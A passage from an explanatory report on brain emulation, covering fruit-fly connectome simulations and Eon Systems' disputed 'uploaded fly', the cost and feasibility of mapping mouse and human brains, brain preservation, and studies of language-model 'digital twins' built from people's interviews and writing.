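The model also made errors. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting a neuron that isn't already receiving other input does nothing. The model therefore missed the effect of an inhibitory neuron called Phantom, which in real flies causes the proboscis to extend, probably by switching off another inhibitory neuron. It was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model's predictions also depend on guesses about transmitters. The team assumed that glutamate always inhibits, although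 in flies it can also excite. When they assumed that it excites, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 percent agreed with experiments. Without the screen of 106 neuron types, where most of the correct predictions were that nothing would happen, the figure was 84 percent. Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's exact firing rates, and claim only that it describes at a coarse level how a sensation leads to a movement.

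Feeding and grooming also suit this kind of model, because flies do them without much learning. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that fly brains are very similar to each other and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. A method that predicts how a fly responds to sugar might therefore do much worse on a person's memories.

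### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards food and eats, while points of light flicker in a picture of a fly's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation to a virtual body. On 8 March Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. He said it had "91% behavior accuracy" using only the connections, the number of synapses in each, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple model of a neuron.

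Those four things were already in Shiu's model. Shiu is now Eon's chief engineer, according to the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, which traced the origins of the virtual fly's parts. Eon joined the parts into a loop. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and Eon's program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body. The program sends instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn left" to the virtual body, whose movements change what the fly senses next.

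| Part of the virtual fly | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | The FlyWire map |
| Strength of each connection | Synapse counts from the map, times one tuned number |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Software's guess from the images |
| How a neuron behaves | One equation for all neurons, with values from earlier experiments |
| Brain activity shown in the video | A separate model of the fly's visual system |
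| Link between brain and body | A few neurons that Eon chose by hand |
| Leg movements in walking and grooming | Controllers in an existing virtual body, NeuroMechFly |
| Learning | None |

In a real fly, thousands of neurons in the ventral nerve cord, which does much the same job as a spinal cord, turn a command to walk into the coordinated movement of six legs. The FlyWire map covers only the brain, so when the brain model produces a command to walk or groom, NeuroMechFly's controllers generate the leg movements.

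As Troitsky Variant explains, the "91% behavior accuracy" figure comes from Shiu's 164 predictions about individual neurons involved in feeding and antennal grooming. Shiu's team tested these predictions before Eon put the model in a body, so the figure doesn't mean that the virtual fly does what a real fly would do about nine times out of ten. Nobody has published a measurement of how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

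### The critics and Eon's answer

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes whole brain emulation. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argued that the virtual body hides mistakes in the brain model. If the controllers can already walk and balance, they turn almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, into something that looks like a fly walking. The foundation also objected that the flickering brain came from the separate visual model, which engineers had trained on a task and which doesn't describe any particular fly.

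*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the blog Preserving Hope, similarly argues that a short program with rules to groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video. The brain model may be doing something more interesting, but the demonstration can't show it.

Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more careful than its announcement and described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress." According to the Preserving Hope essay, the account also called the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative" and said that engineers had chosen some of the links between brain and body rather arbitrarily. Andregg had already conceded in the announcement that the fly can't form long-term memories and that the company couldn't trace the real motor neurons because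 nobody had scanned the body.

Andregg defended the word "upload" in an interview with The Verge, saying that uploading comes in levels and isn't all or nothing. This is reasonable, and Zanichelli and colleagues, one of whom is Shiu, also rate models on several scales. The fly model does well on their scale for connections. But its synapses never change and it has no neuromodulators, so on two other scales it falls at the end labeled "pure simulation". The Preserving Hope essay points out that if such a model counts as a partial upload, then Shiu's model was one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. Most people who hope to be uploaded would not accept a version of themselves that can't learn and has somebody else's trained reflexes.

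By mid-October 2026, Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on how it joined the brain and the body.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of Washington, showed that a convincing walk proves little. The group built a network from the worm's connectome and connected it to the legs of a virtual fly through a second network, which they trained to reproduce the way real flies walk. The virtual fly walked with realistic joint movements and coordination between all six legs.

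This makes no biological sense. A fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than the worm has neurons in its whole body. The trained network had learned to use the worm's activity, as it could presumably have learned to use many other complicated signals. Brunton and colleagues propose that a model shouldn't count as an emulation unless its parts keep their biological meaning. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* linked this result to Eon's claim, but the comparison isn't exact, because Eon didn't train its brain model to walk, and the neurons it used for steering also steer real flies.

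Other groups do train the wiring itself. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* describes a network with the FlyWire map's connections that learned to make a virtual fly start walking, go straight and turn. This is evidence about the fly's wiring only if networks with different wiring do worse after the same training. An earlier virtual fly walked and flew without any connectome. HHMI Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* explains that an ordinary neural network controlled it after learning to imitate films of real flies.

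### The male fly and the video games

In 2026 researchers filled the largest gap in the FlyWire map, the nerve cord, which Eon's virtual fly also lacked. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on their map of one fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Nature* in June. The map suggests that much of a fly's behaviour depends on local circuits linking the senses and muscles of the same part of the body, with the brain coordinating them.

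In September, Google and the Janelia Research Campus announced a complete map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with about 166,700 neurons. Engineers can now in principle follow a signal from the eye through the brain to the motor neurons of the legs, without using separate controllers for part of the path. They still need a model of the muscles, and the map, like FlyWire's, leaves out synaptic strengths and neuromodulators.

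Within four days, programmers were training the male fly's connectome to play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Others put it into *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slash at blocks in time with music. A fly has no neurons for pressing buttons, so a programmer has to choose which neurons receive the picture and which control the game, and then usually trains the system until it plays.

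Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* demonstration's developer admitted that it was overtrained on one song, failed on others and hardly used its visual input. In other projects, a flexible trained program sits on top of the connectome, or the training goes through the connectome itself. Mineault says "the connectome is beside the point" in both cases, since the added program can learn the game without it in the first, and the result reflects the training as well as the fly in the second.

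The games do show that anyone can now download a map of a complete insect nervous system and run a simplified simulation of it. Shiu's team needed about five minutes on a single processor thread to simulate one second of the fly's brain activity, and graphics chips are much faster. For an animal this small, computing power no longer limits emulation.

### What an emulation would have to pass

A simulated fly can behave realistically even if the neural activity behind its behavior is wrong, so a test has to examine that activity too. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns and tracks its direction. An emulated fly should have the same patch, and it should move by the right amount when the fly turns. The Carboncopies Foundation's criteria include this, along with realistic shifts between internal states and the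 memories of an individual animal.

A simulated fly should also learn from experience. A male fly remembers being rejected by a female and behaves differently afterwards, and a simulated male should too. The male map at least covers the right sex for this test, but a map made once, after death, can't show how synapses change with experience. Researchers have to discover the rules for those changes in living flies and add them to the model.

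The model should also predict the effects of interfering with the brain in ways its builders didn't use to tune it. Shiu's experiments with light are a good start, but they mostly tested whether one movement happened. Ideally, researchers would measure how every neuron affects every other one, but the fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion pairs, far too many to measure. Dean Pospisil and his colleagues propose measuring only the pairs that share a synapse, which are about 0.01 percent of the total, or two million. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. Randi's experiments suggest that this is often false in the worm, so researchers would need to check it in the fly first.

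Reproducing an individual's memory is the hardest test and the closest to what people mean by uploading. Even genetically identical flies differ in their habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right that lasts for days. Researchers could record the preferences of ten living flies, map their brains, and ask someone who hadn't seen the records to predict each fly's preference from its emulation. If flies are equally likely to prefer either side, guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries. Repeating the experiment with a trained habit, such as avoiding a particular smell, would test whether a map can preserve a memory.

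It is too late to find out what the FlyWire female had learned, because scientists had finished imaging her brain by 2018. Researchers would have to study an animal while it is alive and then map the same animal's brain. In the closest project of this kind, researchers recorded about 70,000 of a young zebrafish's neurons for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and they are now reconstructing the connections between neurons in the same fish. That will allow a much stricter test of whether a map can predict a brain's activity. But zebrafish of this age have formed few memories and show little individuality, so researchers will learn much less about whether a map can preserve what makes one animal different from another.

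## What digitising a mouse or human brain would take

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Nobody has a complete connectome of a mouse or human brain. The largest pieces of mammalian brain mapped down to the synapse are about a cubic millimetre each. A team from Harvard and Google published one in 2024, using tissue removed from a woman's temporal lobe during epilepsy surgery. MICrONS, a consortium of American laboratories, published the other in 2025, from the visual cortex of a mouse.

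### Two cubic millimetres of cortex

Like the zebrafish team, the MICrONS researchers recorded from their animal before they mapped it. The mouse's neurons made a protein that glows when a cell is active, and a microscope filmed about 75,000 of them for nearly twenty hours over six days. The researchers then killed the mouse and imaged the same block of cortex. Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had checked and corrected the axons (output fibres) of about 1,700 of those neurons, fewer than 2 percent.

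The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, with no recordings of their activity. Experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron in the map, and the first release included 104 fully corrected neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for the sample's share of a human brain, 0.00007 percent and 0.000001 percent. The sample measures about 1.05 cubic millimetres and a human brain 1 to 1.4 million, so the true share is between 0.000075 and 0.0001 percent, or roughly one part in a million. The smaller figure can't be right, because it would imply a brain of about 100 litres.

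### Why mapping a brain destroys it

A brain starts to decay within minutes of losing its blood supply. To stop this, technicians pump a fixative such as glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. It links neighbouring proteins into a rigid mesh, which holds the synapses in place but kills every cell. They then stain the tissue with a heavy metal such as osmium, which sticks to cell membranes and makes them visible under an electron microscope. Finally, they set the tissue in resin.

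Electrons barely penetrate tissue, so the slices have to be extremely thin. The Harvard team cut its 0.17-millimetre-thick human sample into more than 5,000 slices. Some microscopes instead photograph the surface of the block, then shave or burn that layer away to expose the next, until no tissue is left.

No gentler method comes close to the necessary detail. The sharpest MRI scans of living people have blocks of 0.04 cubic millimetres. At the density of the human sample, each block holds about 600 neurons and six million synapses, which the scanner averages into one value. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer millimetre or so. X-rays pass through much thicker pieces. Researchers plan to use about ten synchrotrons, which are ring-shaped machines that produce intense X-rays, to image a whole human brain in slabs two or three millimetres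 thick. At the current speed of one cubic millimetre per minute, that would take a little over two years. But the resolution is 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show the thinnest axons, at about 50 nanometres wide. X-rays can resolve single synapses in small specimens, but the dose damages the tissue.

Once the images exist, software has to follow each fibre from one slice to the next. An axon a millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices that are 20 nanometres thick. If the software makes the right match 99.99 percent of the time, its chance of following that axon to the end without a mistake is 0.9999^50,000, or less than 1 percent. Some mistakes break one neuron into pieces, and others fuse two neurons into one. A single fusion can give a neuron thousands of connections that belong to its neighbour, so people have to look for both kinds of mistake. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit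 fly neuron and can take 40 hours for a large neuron in a mouse's cortex.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a line one millimetre long has 100,000 points, so a cubic millimetre has 100,000³, or 10^15. At two bytes per point, storing a cubic millimetre would take two petabytes (two million gigabytes). A mouse brain, at about 500 cubic millimetres, would take 1,000 petabytes, or one exabyte. A human brain would take 2 to 2.8 million petabytes, or 2 to 2.8 zettabytes.

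The best electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. Allowing for changing samples and repairs, such a machine images at most about 200 million points per second. Together with the price of turning images into finished neurons, this gives a rough budget:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Raw images at 10 nanometres | 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
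| Time on one microscope | about 80 years | about 190,000 years |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at $1,000 per neuron | $70 billion | $86 trillion |

Reconstructing each neuron in the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae brought this down to about $100. A mammal's neurons are larger and more tangled, and in rodents proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. An estimate based on that price is probably too pessimistic, though, because the price comes from the hardest cells. About 52 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny.

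Compression makes storage less of a problem. Uncompressed images of a human brain would fill at least an eighth of the world's 2025 storage capacity of about 16 zettabytes. Software can shrink these images 128-fold, to around 20 exabytes, without spoiling the tracing of neurons.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that digitising a mouse brain could take 17 years. Running twenty microscopes for about five years would cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, so the $7 billion in the table is the bottom of Wellcome's range. Max Schons recalls in *Building Brains on a Computer* that after reading the estimate he thought brain emulation was absurd. He later led the 2025 report with Zanichelli and changed his mind.

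Software has lowered the estimate most. In 2025 Google researchers described PATHFINDER, a program that joins fragments of neurons and then judges whether the result has the shape of a real one. They reported that it lets proofreaders work 84 times as fast, covering up to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours to proofread, which would cost roughly $75 million at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders earn. Without the speedup it would cost over $6 billion, close to Wellcome's lower figure. Even with the speedup, a human brain would cost about $180 billion. The reported speed comes from a preprint that used high-quality images.

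Another saving may come from expansion microscopy, which a group at MIT introduced in 2015. Researchers soak the fixed tissue in a gel like the one in disposable nappies, then add water, and the tissue swells evenly to as much as twenty times its size. Ordinary light microscopes, which can't normally distinguish anything under about 200 nanometres, can then show synapses. They can also show fluorescent labels on particular proteins, whereas electron microscopes produce only shades of grey. The best demonstration so far imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six and a half hours. That is slower than the big electron microscopes, but the instrument is much cheaper.

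The nonprofit research group E11 Bio wants to make tracing easier by giving every neuron its own combination of 18 proteins, so that software can recognise two fragments of the same cell even with a gap between them. This improved automatic tracing eightfold in a piece of mouse hippocampus. But viruses have to deliver the genes for the proteins while the animal is alive, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a leading virus given through the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. To be downloaded this way, a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying.

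Schons now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Scaling up a thousandfold, he gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome, but he then suggests tens of billions for the first human emulation. His figures don't quite agree, because an emulation would have to include a connectome. As he says, these are optimistic guesses, and his margin of error for the mouse is a factor of ten.

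### Computing power

When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, the only complete connectome was the worm's. They estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail matters. The fastest supercomputer at the time had just reached the bottom of that range. xAI's data centre in Memphis is well inside it, at about 10^20.

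Schons estimates that the simplest workable model of a mouse brain would run on about 20 current graphics chips, and one of a human brain on about 20,000. In 2024 a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai came close to that scale, simulating 86 billion neurons on some 14,000 chips. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, because the chips spent much of that time waiting for data from each other. Data transfer between chips has improved much more slowly than calculation, so it is now the worse bottleneck.

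The Fudan team had no human connectome, so they inferred the connections from MRI scans of one author's brain, in blocks three millimetres on a side. At the density of the Harvard sample, a block of cortex that size would contain over 400,000 neurons. The model's activity resembled the author's brain scans in some respects, but it was not a copy of his brain, because the scans do not show the wiring between individual cells.

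As with the worm, data for setting the model's parameters is scarcer than computing power. A chip from the 1980s could already run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Computing power would matter again if the model had to include the chemistry inside each cell.

### Recording a living brain

The most direct way to find those parameters is to record what every neuron does in a living brain. No one has recorded even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The largest recording from a mouse covers about a million neurons near the brain's surface, at two images a second, with the mouse's head held still. In people, surgeons have inserted probes during operations and recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time for 10 to 20 minutes.

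Schons estimates that following every neuron in a human brain, at 200 measurements a second, would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second. The million-neuron mouse recording produces two million. He thinks the rate has risen about a thousandfold in forty years, and at that pace, closing the remaining 8.6-million-fold gap would take about ninety years. This estimate is optimistic because it compares a person with a genetically altered mouse that has a glass window in place of part of its skull. Zanichelli and colleagues expect cell-by-cell recordings of a whole human brain to remain "permanently out of reach".

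Structural mapping has no such barrier, because a preserved brain doesn't move or age, so a laboratory can take as long as necessary to map it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore favour learning in small animals how a neuron's shape and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains.

A 2021 experiment by Holler and colleagues gives this plan some support. They measured how strongly pairs of neurons affected each other in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were stronger, and the relationship was reliable enough to estimate a synapse's strength from its size. So a connectome may contain some of the information about synaptic strength that it seems to leave out.

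But recordings may not determine a neuron's parameters either. Different combinations of ion channels and synaptic strengths can produce the same pattern of firing, so a model with the wrong combination can match every recording yet respond differently to a drug or a new situation. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that began in 2005, had a related problem. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. The project's main achievement was a model of 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, with 14.2 billion synapses placed mainly where branches of neighbouring cells came close together. Its activity resembled that of living cortex, but the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model is realistic only "in the statistical sense". That might be good enough for studying rats in general, but not for downloading a person, whose memories are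 presumably in the particular connections that a statistical model fills in at random.

### What even a complete map leaves out

Chemistry remains the largest gap. Researchers have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain but have sensors for only a few. Roughly half of the peptides are signalling molecules of the kind that confounded predictions in the worm. In expanded tissue, researchers can label about 20 proteins in the same specimen, and Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds.

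A map of a brain's connections can't show how they change with experience, whether the brain is a person's or a fly's. Synapses strengthen within minutes of use, and neurons grow and lose branches over days and weeks. Zanichelli and colleagues' computing estimates for mouse and human brains leave out long-term changes in synapses. A person emulated without those changes might remember her childhood but could never form another lasting memory.

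People also disagree about how much of the body an emulation needs. A copy of only a pianist's brain would lack her spinal cord and hands, and hormones affect a person's mood from hour to hour. But people who lose limbs, eyes or organs are still recognisably themselves. A rough simulated body would probably be enough to preserve memories and character.

### Whether preserved tissue keeps memories

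Since a fixed brain can be stored, some people hope to have theirs preserved now and downloaded when the technology exists. This works only if memories survive as structure after all brain activity has stopped, and there is good evidence that they do. Surgeons repairing the largest arteries sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients wake up with their memories. Worms trained to associate a smell with food have remembered the association after being frozen and revived. But in both cases the whole living brain recovered, including its chemistry, so these cases don't show that the parts visible under a microscope are enough to recover a memory.

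The Brain Preservation Foundation, an American charity, offered prizes for preserving a whole mammalian brain so well that its connections could still be traced. Robert McIntyre and his colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit's brain and the large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig's. They pumped glutaraldehyde and then antifreeze into each brain and cooled it to about −135 °C. Electron microscope images of samples showed intact synapses throughout. The foundation required only that the structure survive. Nobody has read a memory out of a preserved mammal's brain, and glutaraldehyde rules out reviving the original tissue by any known means.

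In a survey published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues, both of whom work on brain preservation, asked 312 neuroscientists about memory and brain emulation. About 70 percent agreed that patterns of connection and the strengths of synapses are the main things that maintain long-term memories, but respondents disagreed about which physical details matter. Their median estimate of the chance that anyone could extract a long-term memory from a static snapshot of a brain was about 40 percent, and it was about the same for the chance that a preserved brain contains enough to build an emulation. The median respondent expected an emulated mouse around 2065 and an emulated human around 2125.

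Practitioners of brain preservation are a little more confident about the basis of memory. In a survey by McKenzie and colleagues, 17 of the 21 who answered the question agreed that memory lies mainly in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths. When asked what evidence would make them 95 percent sure that a brain's memories and identity had survived, 17 said traceable connections would be enough, but four said no indirect measurement of this kind would convince them. One wanted experiments showing that preserved connections go together with preserved memories in a mammal. That seems the right standard, but no one has yet shown this.

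Patients also rarely die in laboratory conditions. Most respondents thought there was an even chance that the great majority of synapses would become untraceable within a few hours to a few days after the heart stops, even with the head on ice. Starting preservation before death, as researchers do with laboratory animals, would give the best results, but the law generally forbids this. McKenzie and colleagues list the most likely causes of failed preservation as poor quality even in good conditions, distance from a team that can do the work, and mistakes during the procedure.

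Several organisations offer to preserve people or are working towards it. Alcor, in Arizona, has stored patients in liquid nitrogen since the 1970s, and the European Biostasis Foundation does so in Switzerland. Both use antifreeze without fixing the tissue first, partly in the hope that future doctors could revive the original body. Nectome, which McIntyre co-founded, bases its work on the prize-winning method. In 2018 he told MIT Technology Review that the procedure, which he wanted to offer to terminally ill people while they were still alive, would be "100 percent fatal". MIT soon ended its collaboration with the company.

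### Would superintelligence make minds downloadable?

The usual expectation is that machines much better than people at science would soon overcome these obstacles. Schons's most optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, possibly delayed by another 20 to 50 years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, called human emulation "a matter of when, not if" and likely a few decades away. Its article isn't independent support, because it describes the 2025 report, which one of the institute's scientists co-wrote. Neither forecast assumes help from a superintelligence, so both could be much too late if one arrived in the 2030s.

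The case that a superintelligence could do this starts with tracing, the most expensive part of a connectome and the easiest to automate. Quite modest AI has already cut its cost dramatically. A superintelligence could also write better models of neurons, design faster microscopes, and run thousands of experiments at once. Expansion microscopy is an encouraging precedent. It enlarges the specimen to get around what had looked like a firm limit on optical microscopes, the wavelength of light. A mind cleverer than ours would presumably find more tricks of this kind. Laboratories have already sliced and imaged one cubic millimetre of brain, and no obvious law of physics rules out doing the same for 1.2 million. With enough machines in parallel, the job could take a year.

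Protein folding shows how a difficult inference can suddenly become easy. Biologists struggled for decades to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, until DeepMind's AlphaFold did it in 2020 about as accurately as many experiments. A system that learned to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules would remove what looks like the most permanent obstacle, the need to record living human brains.

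However, AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection of neurons with their shape, chemistry and behaviour all measured in the same cells. A superintelligence couldn't deduce one, so it would have to get laboratories to make the measurements. Some of these take a fixed amount of time, however clever the experimenter. To find out which changes in a synapse preserve a memory for a year, someone has to wait a year. Fixatives, stains and gels also need time to soak into tissue, and neurons need time to grow.

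Schons similarly expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent stages, each of which can go wrong. On Wellcome's schedule for the mouse, a 17-year project would still take five years if AI did everything except the imaging instantly. Further gains would have to come from building more microscopes. At today's speeds, scanning one human brain in a year would require about 190,000 of the largest microscopes, which cost up to $10 million each. A superintelligence would surely design something better, but people or robots would still have to build and test it.

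The delay might be only a decade or two, which matters little to someone whose brain is already in storage. A bigger problem is that the first emulations probably won't be of any particular person. Schons expects researchers to build a generic human brain from many individuals' data, because no single brain can supply enough. To emulate a specific woman, a team would then have to find out which of her details the generic model got wrong, and they can slice her brain only once. If her memories later turned out to depend on a protein that nobody had labelled, the remaining slices might still contain it, or the microscope might have burned it away.

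I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could happen in full without settling whether human minds could then be downloaded. Superintelligence would very probably make human connectomes affordable, and it would improve the odds of working out how to run them. But we don't yet know whether a preserved brain holds enough information to restore a person's memories, and superintelligence could not recover information that was lost. People are already choosing between preservation methods without knowing whether their memories depend on the brain's connections or its chemistry. Freezing keeps more of the chemistry but risks damaging the connections, while glutaraldehyde keeps the connections but loses some of the chemistry.

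## Digital doubles made from a person's words

Ray Kurzweil's father Fredric, a musician, died in 1970, long before anyone could have mapped his brain. In 2016 Kurzweil began building a chatbot from the papers his father left. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the project digitised thousands of documents, including lecture notes, love letters and letters asking for work. Kurzweil said you could ask the chatbot anything and it would give an answer "similar to what I remember he would have said". His daughter Amy, who wrote a book about the project, explains in the podcast episode *Simulation = Memory + Emotion* that the program searches her grandfather's writings for something that answers the question. PC Gamer quotes Ray Kurzweil as saying that it was "a little bit like talking to him".

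Kurzweil also hopes to recreate his father more fully. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts that he wants a future AI to combine 50 boxes of papers with DNA from his father's grave and memories that nanobots would copy from the brains of people who knew him. He also intends to make a replica of himself, and thinks everyone will have that option in the late 2020s. His 2024 book describes a more ambitious copy, "You 2", which nanobots would make from a living person's brain. It should be able to pass for that person with someone who knew them.

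If a program made only from her words could convince the same people, the nanobots would be unnecessary. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt comes close to claiming this in *Virtually Human*. Rothblatt's publisher describes the "mindfile", the record people build up by posting and blogging, as "essentially a back-up copy of your mind".

### How engineers make one

Researchers call such a program a digital twin. Most now start with a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The easiest way to make it imitate a particular person is to put an interview with her, or her survey answers, into the prompt and tell the model to reply as she would. If she has left too much text to fit in the prompt, software can search it during the conversation and add only the relevant passages, a method called retrieval. Researchers can also fine-tune the model,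 which means training it further on her messages until its replies resemble hers.

Some systems mix these methods. The twin in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) combines a short description of the person in its prompt, extra training that all the twins share, and a small adjustment to the network's internal activity for each individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls any such twin "a lossy representation" because no set of inputs captures everything about a person.

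### What a two-hour interview adds

The best-known test is a Stanford study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), in which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then took surveys, personality tests and some games played for money, and repeated them two weeks later. The team gave a language model different amounts of information about each person and asked it to predict that person's answers. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, for most of this work.

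These are the results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

| Source of the answers | Match with the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts such as age and party | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
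| Another model given the same, and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews help. People give the same answers as before only 79.5 percent of the time, so researchers often divide a twin's score by that figure. This gives 92 percent for the model with interviews and surveys, but it also gives 75 percent for a program that uses no information about the individual and always picks the most common answer.

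A twin could score higher than 79.5 percent. Suppose each person gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88 percent of the time. Her answers on two occasions would match about 79 percent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a program that always gave her usual answer would match her 88 percent of the time. The twins may therefore be further from the best possible score than the comparison suggests.

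The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model presumably had to rely on what it knew about similar people.

The two-hour interviews about participants' lives didn't help the model predict their choices in money games, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with interviews and surveys was off by 0.29 on average. Assuming that everyone made the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

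### Right about the group, wrong about the person

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University tested twins on less familiar questions. They made each twin from one person's existing answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to the twins. The studies covered subjects from privacy to luxury goods and measured 164 outcomes.

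The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect and the score falls as the twin's answer gets further from the person's. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers improved the score by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

People's own words helped the twins tell them apart. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic version. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence, and accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between people.

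Peng and colleagues show that accuracy and correlation can give different results, using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other answers 4. The first two pairs of twins below come from their example, and the third pair has the real answers swapped.

| | First person | Second person | Average | Mean error |
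|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| Twins from demographics only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Twins from detailed answers | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Twins with the answers swapped | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The demographic twins match the group average but don't distinguish the two people. The detailed twins correctly show which person feels less in control, but their answers are no closer to either person's, and their average is wrong. Both pairs have an accuracy of 0.83 because each twin's answer is off by one point, which is a sixth of the scale. The swapped twins match both the group average and how much the two people differ, but they are wrong about each person.

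A model can do well on averages without representing any real person. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one built without interviews or records of individuals. On new survey questions, only about 5 percent of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models infer people's personality scores from their writing, and most gave scores close to what they would have guessed for anyone. The paper warns that a low average error does not prove that a model's behaviour is individualised.

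The Columbia twins had the same tendency. Their answers varied less than the people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also too accurate on factual questions, correctly answering some that their human counterparts got wrong.

The revised Stanford study checked whether its twins had this problem too. Those made from demographic facts did, agreeing with a generic model 75 percent of the time and with the actual person only 61 percent. The twins made from interviews and surveys showed modest but real individuality, agreeing with the person 73 percent of the time and with the generic model 64 percent.

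Better models may explain some of the difference between the two studies. But when Peng's team repeated its tests with several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, the best correlation with any set-up was 0.23. The difference in questions probably matters more. The Stanford twins had to predict attitudes from a person's account of her life and her other attitudes, while many of the Columbia questions were about situations the participants had never discussed. The Stanford twins' failure on the money games fits this explanation, because there they also had to go beyond what people had said.

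### Fooling people who know you

Kurzweil's test for You 2 is a conversation with someone who knew the original, and researchers have begun to run small versions of it.

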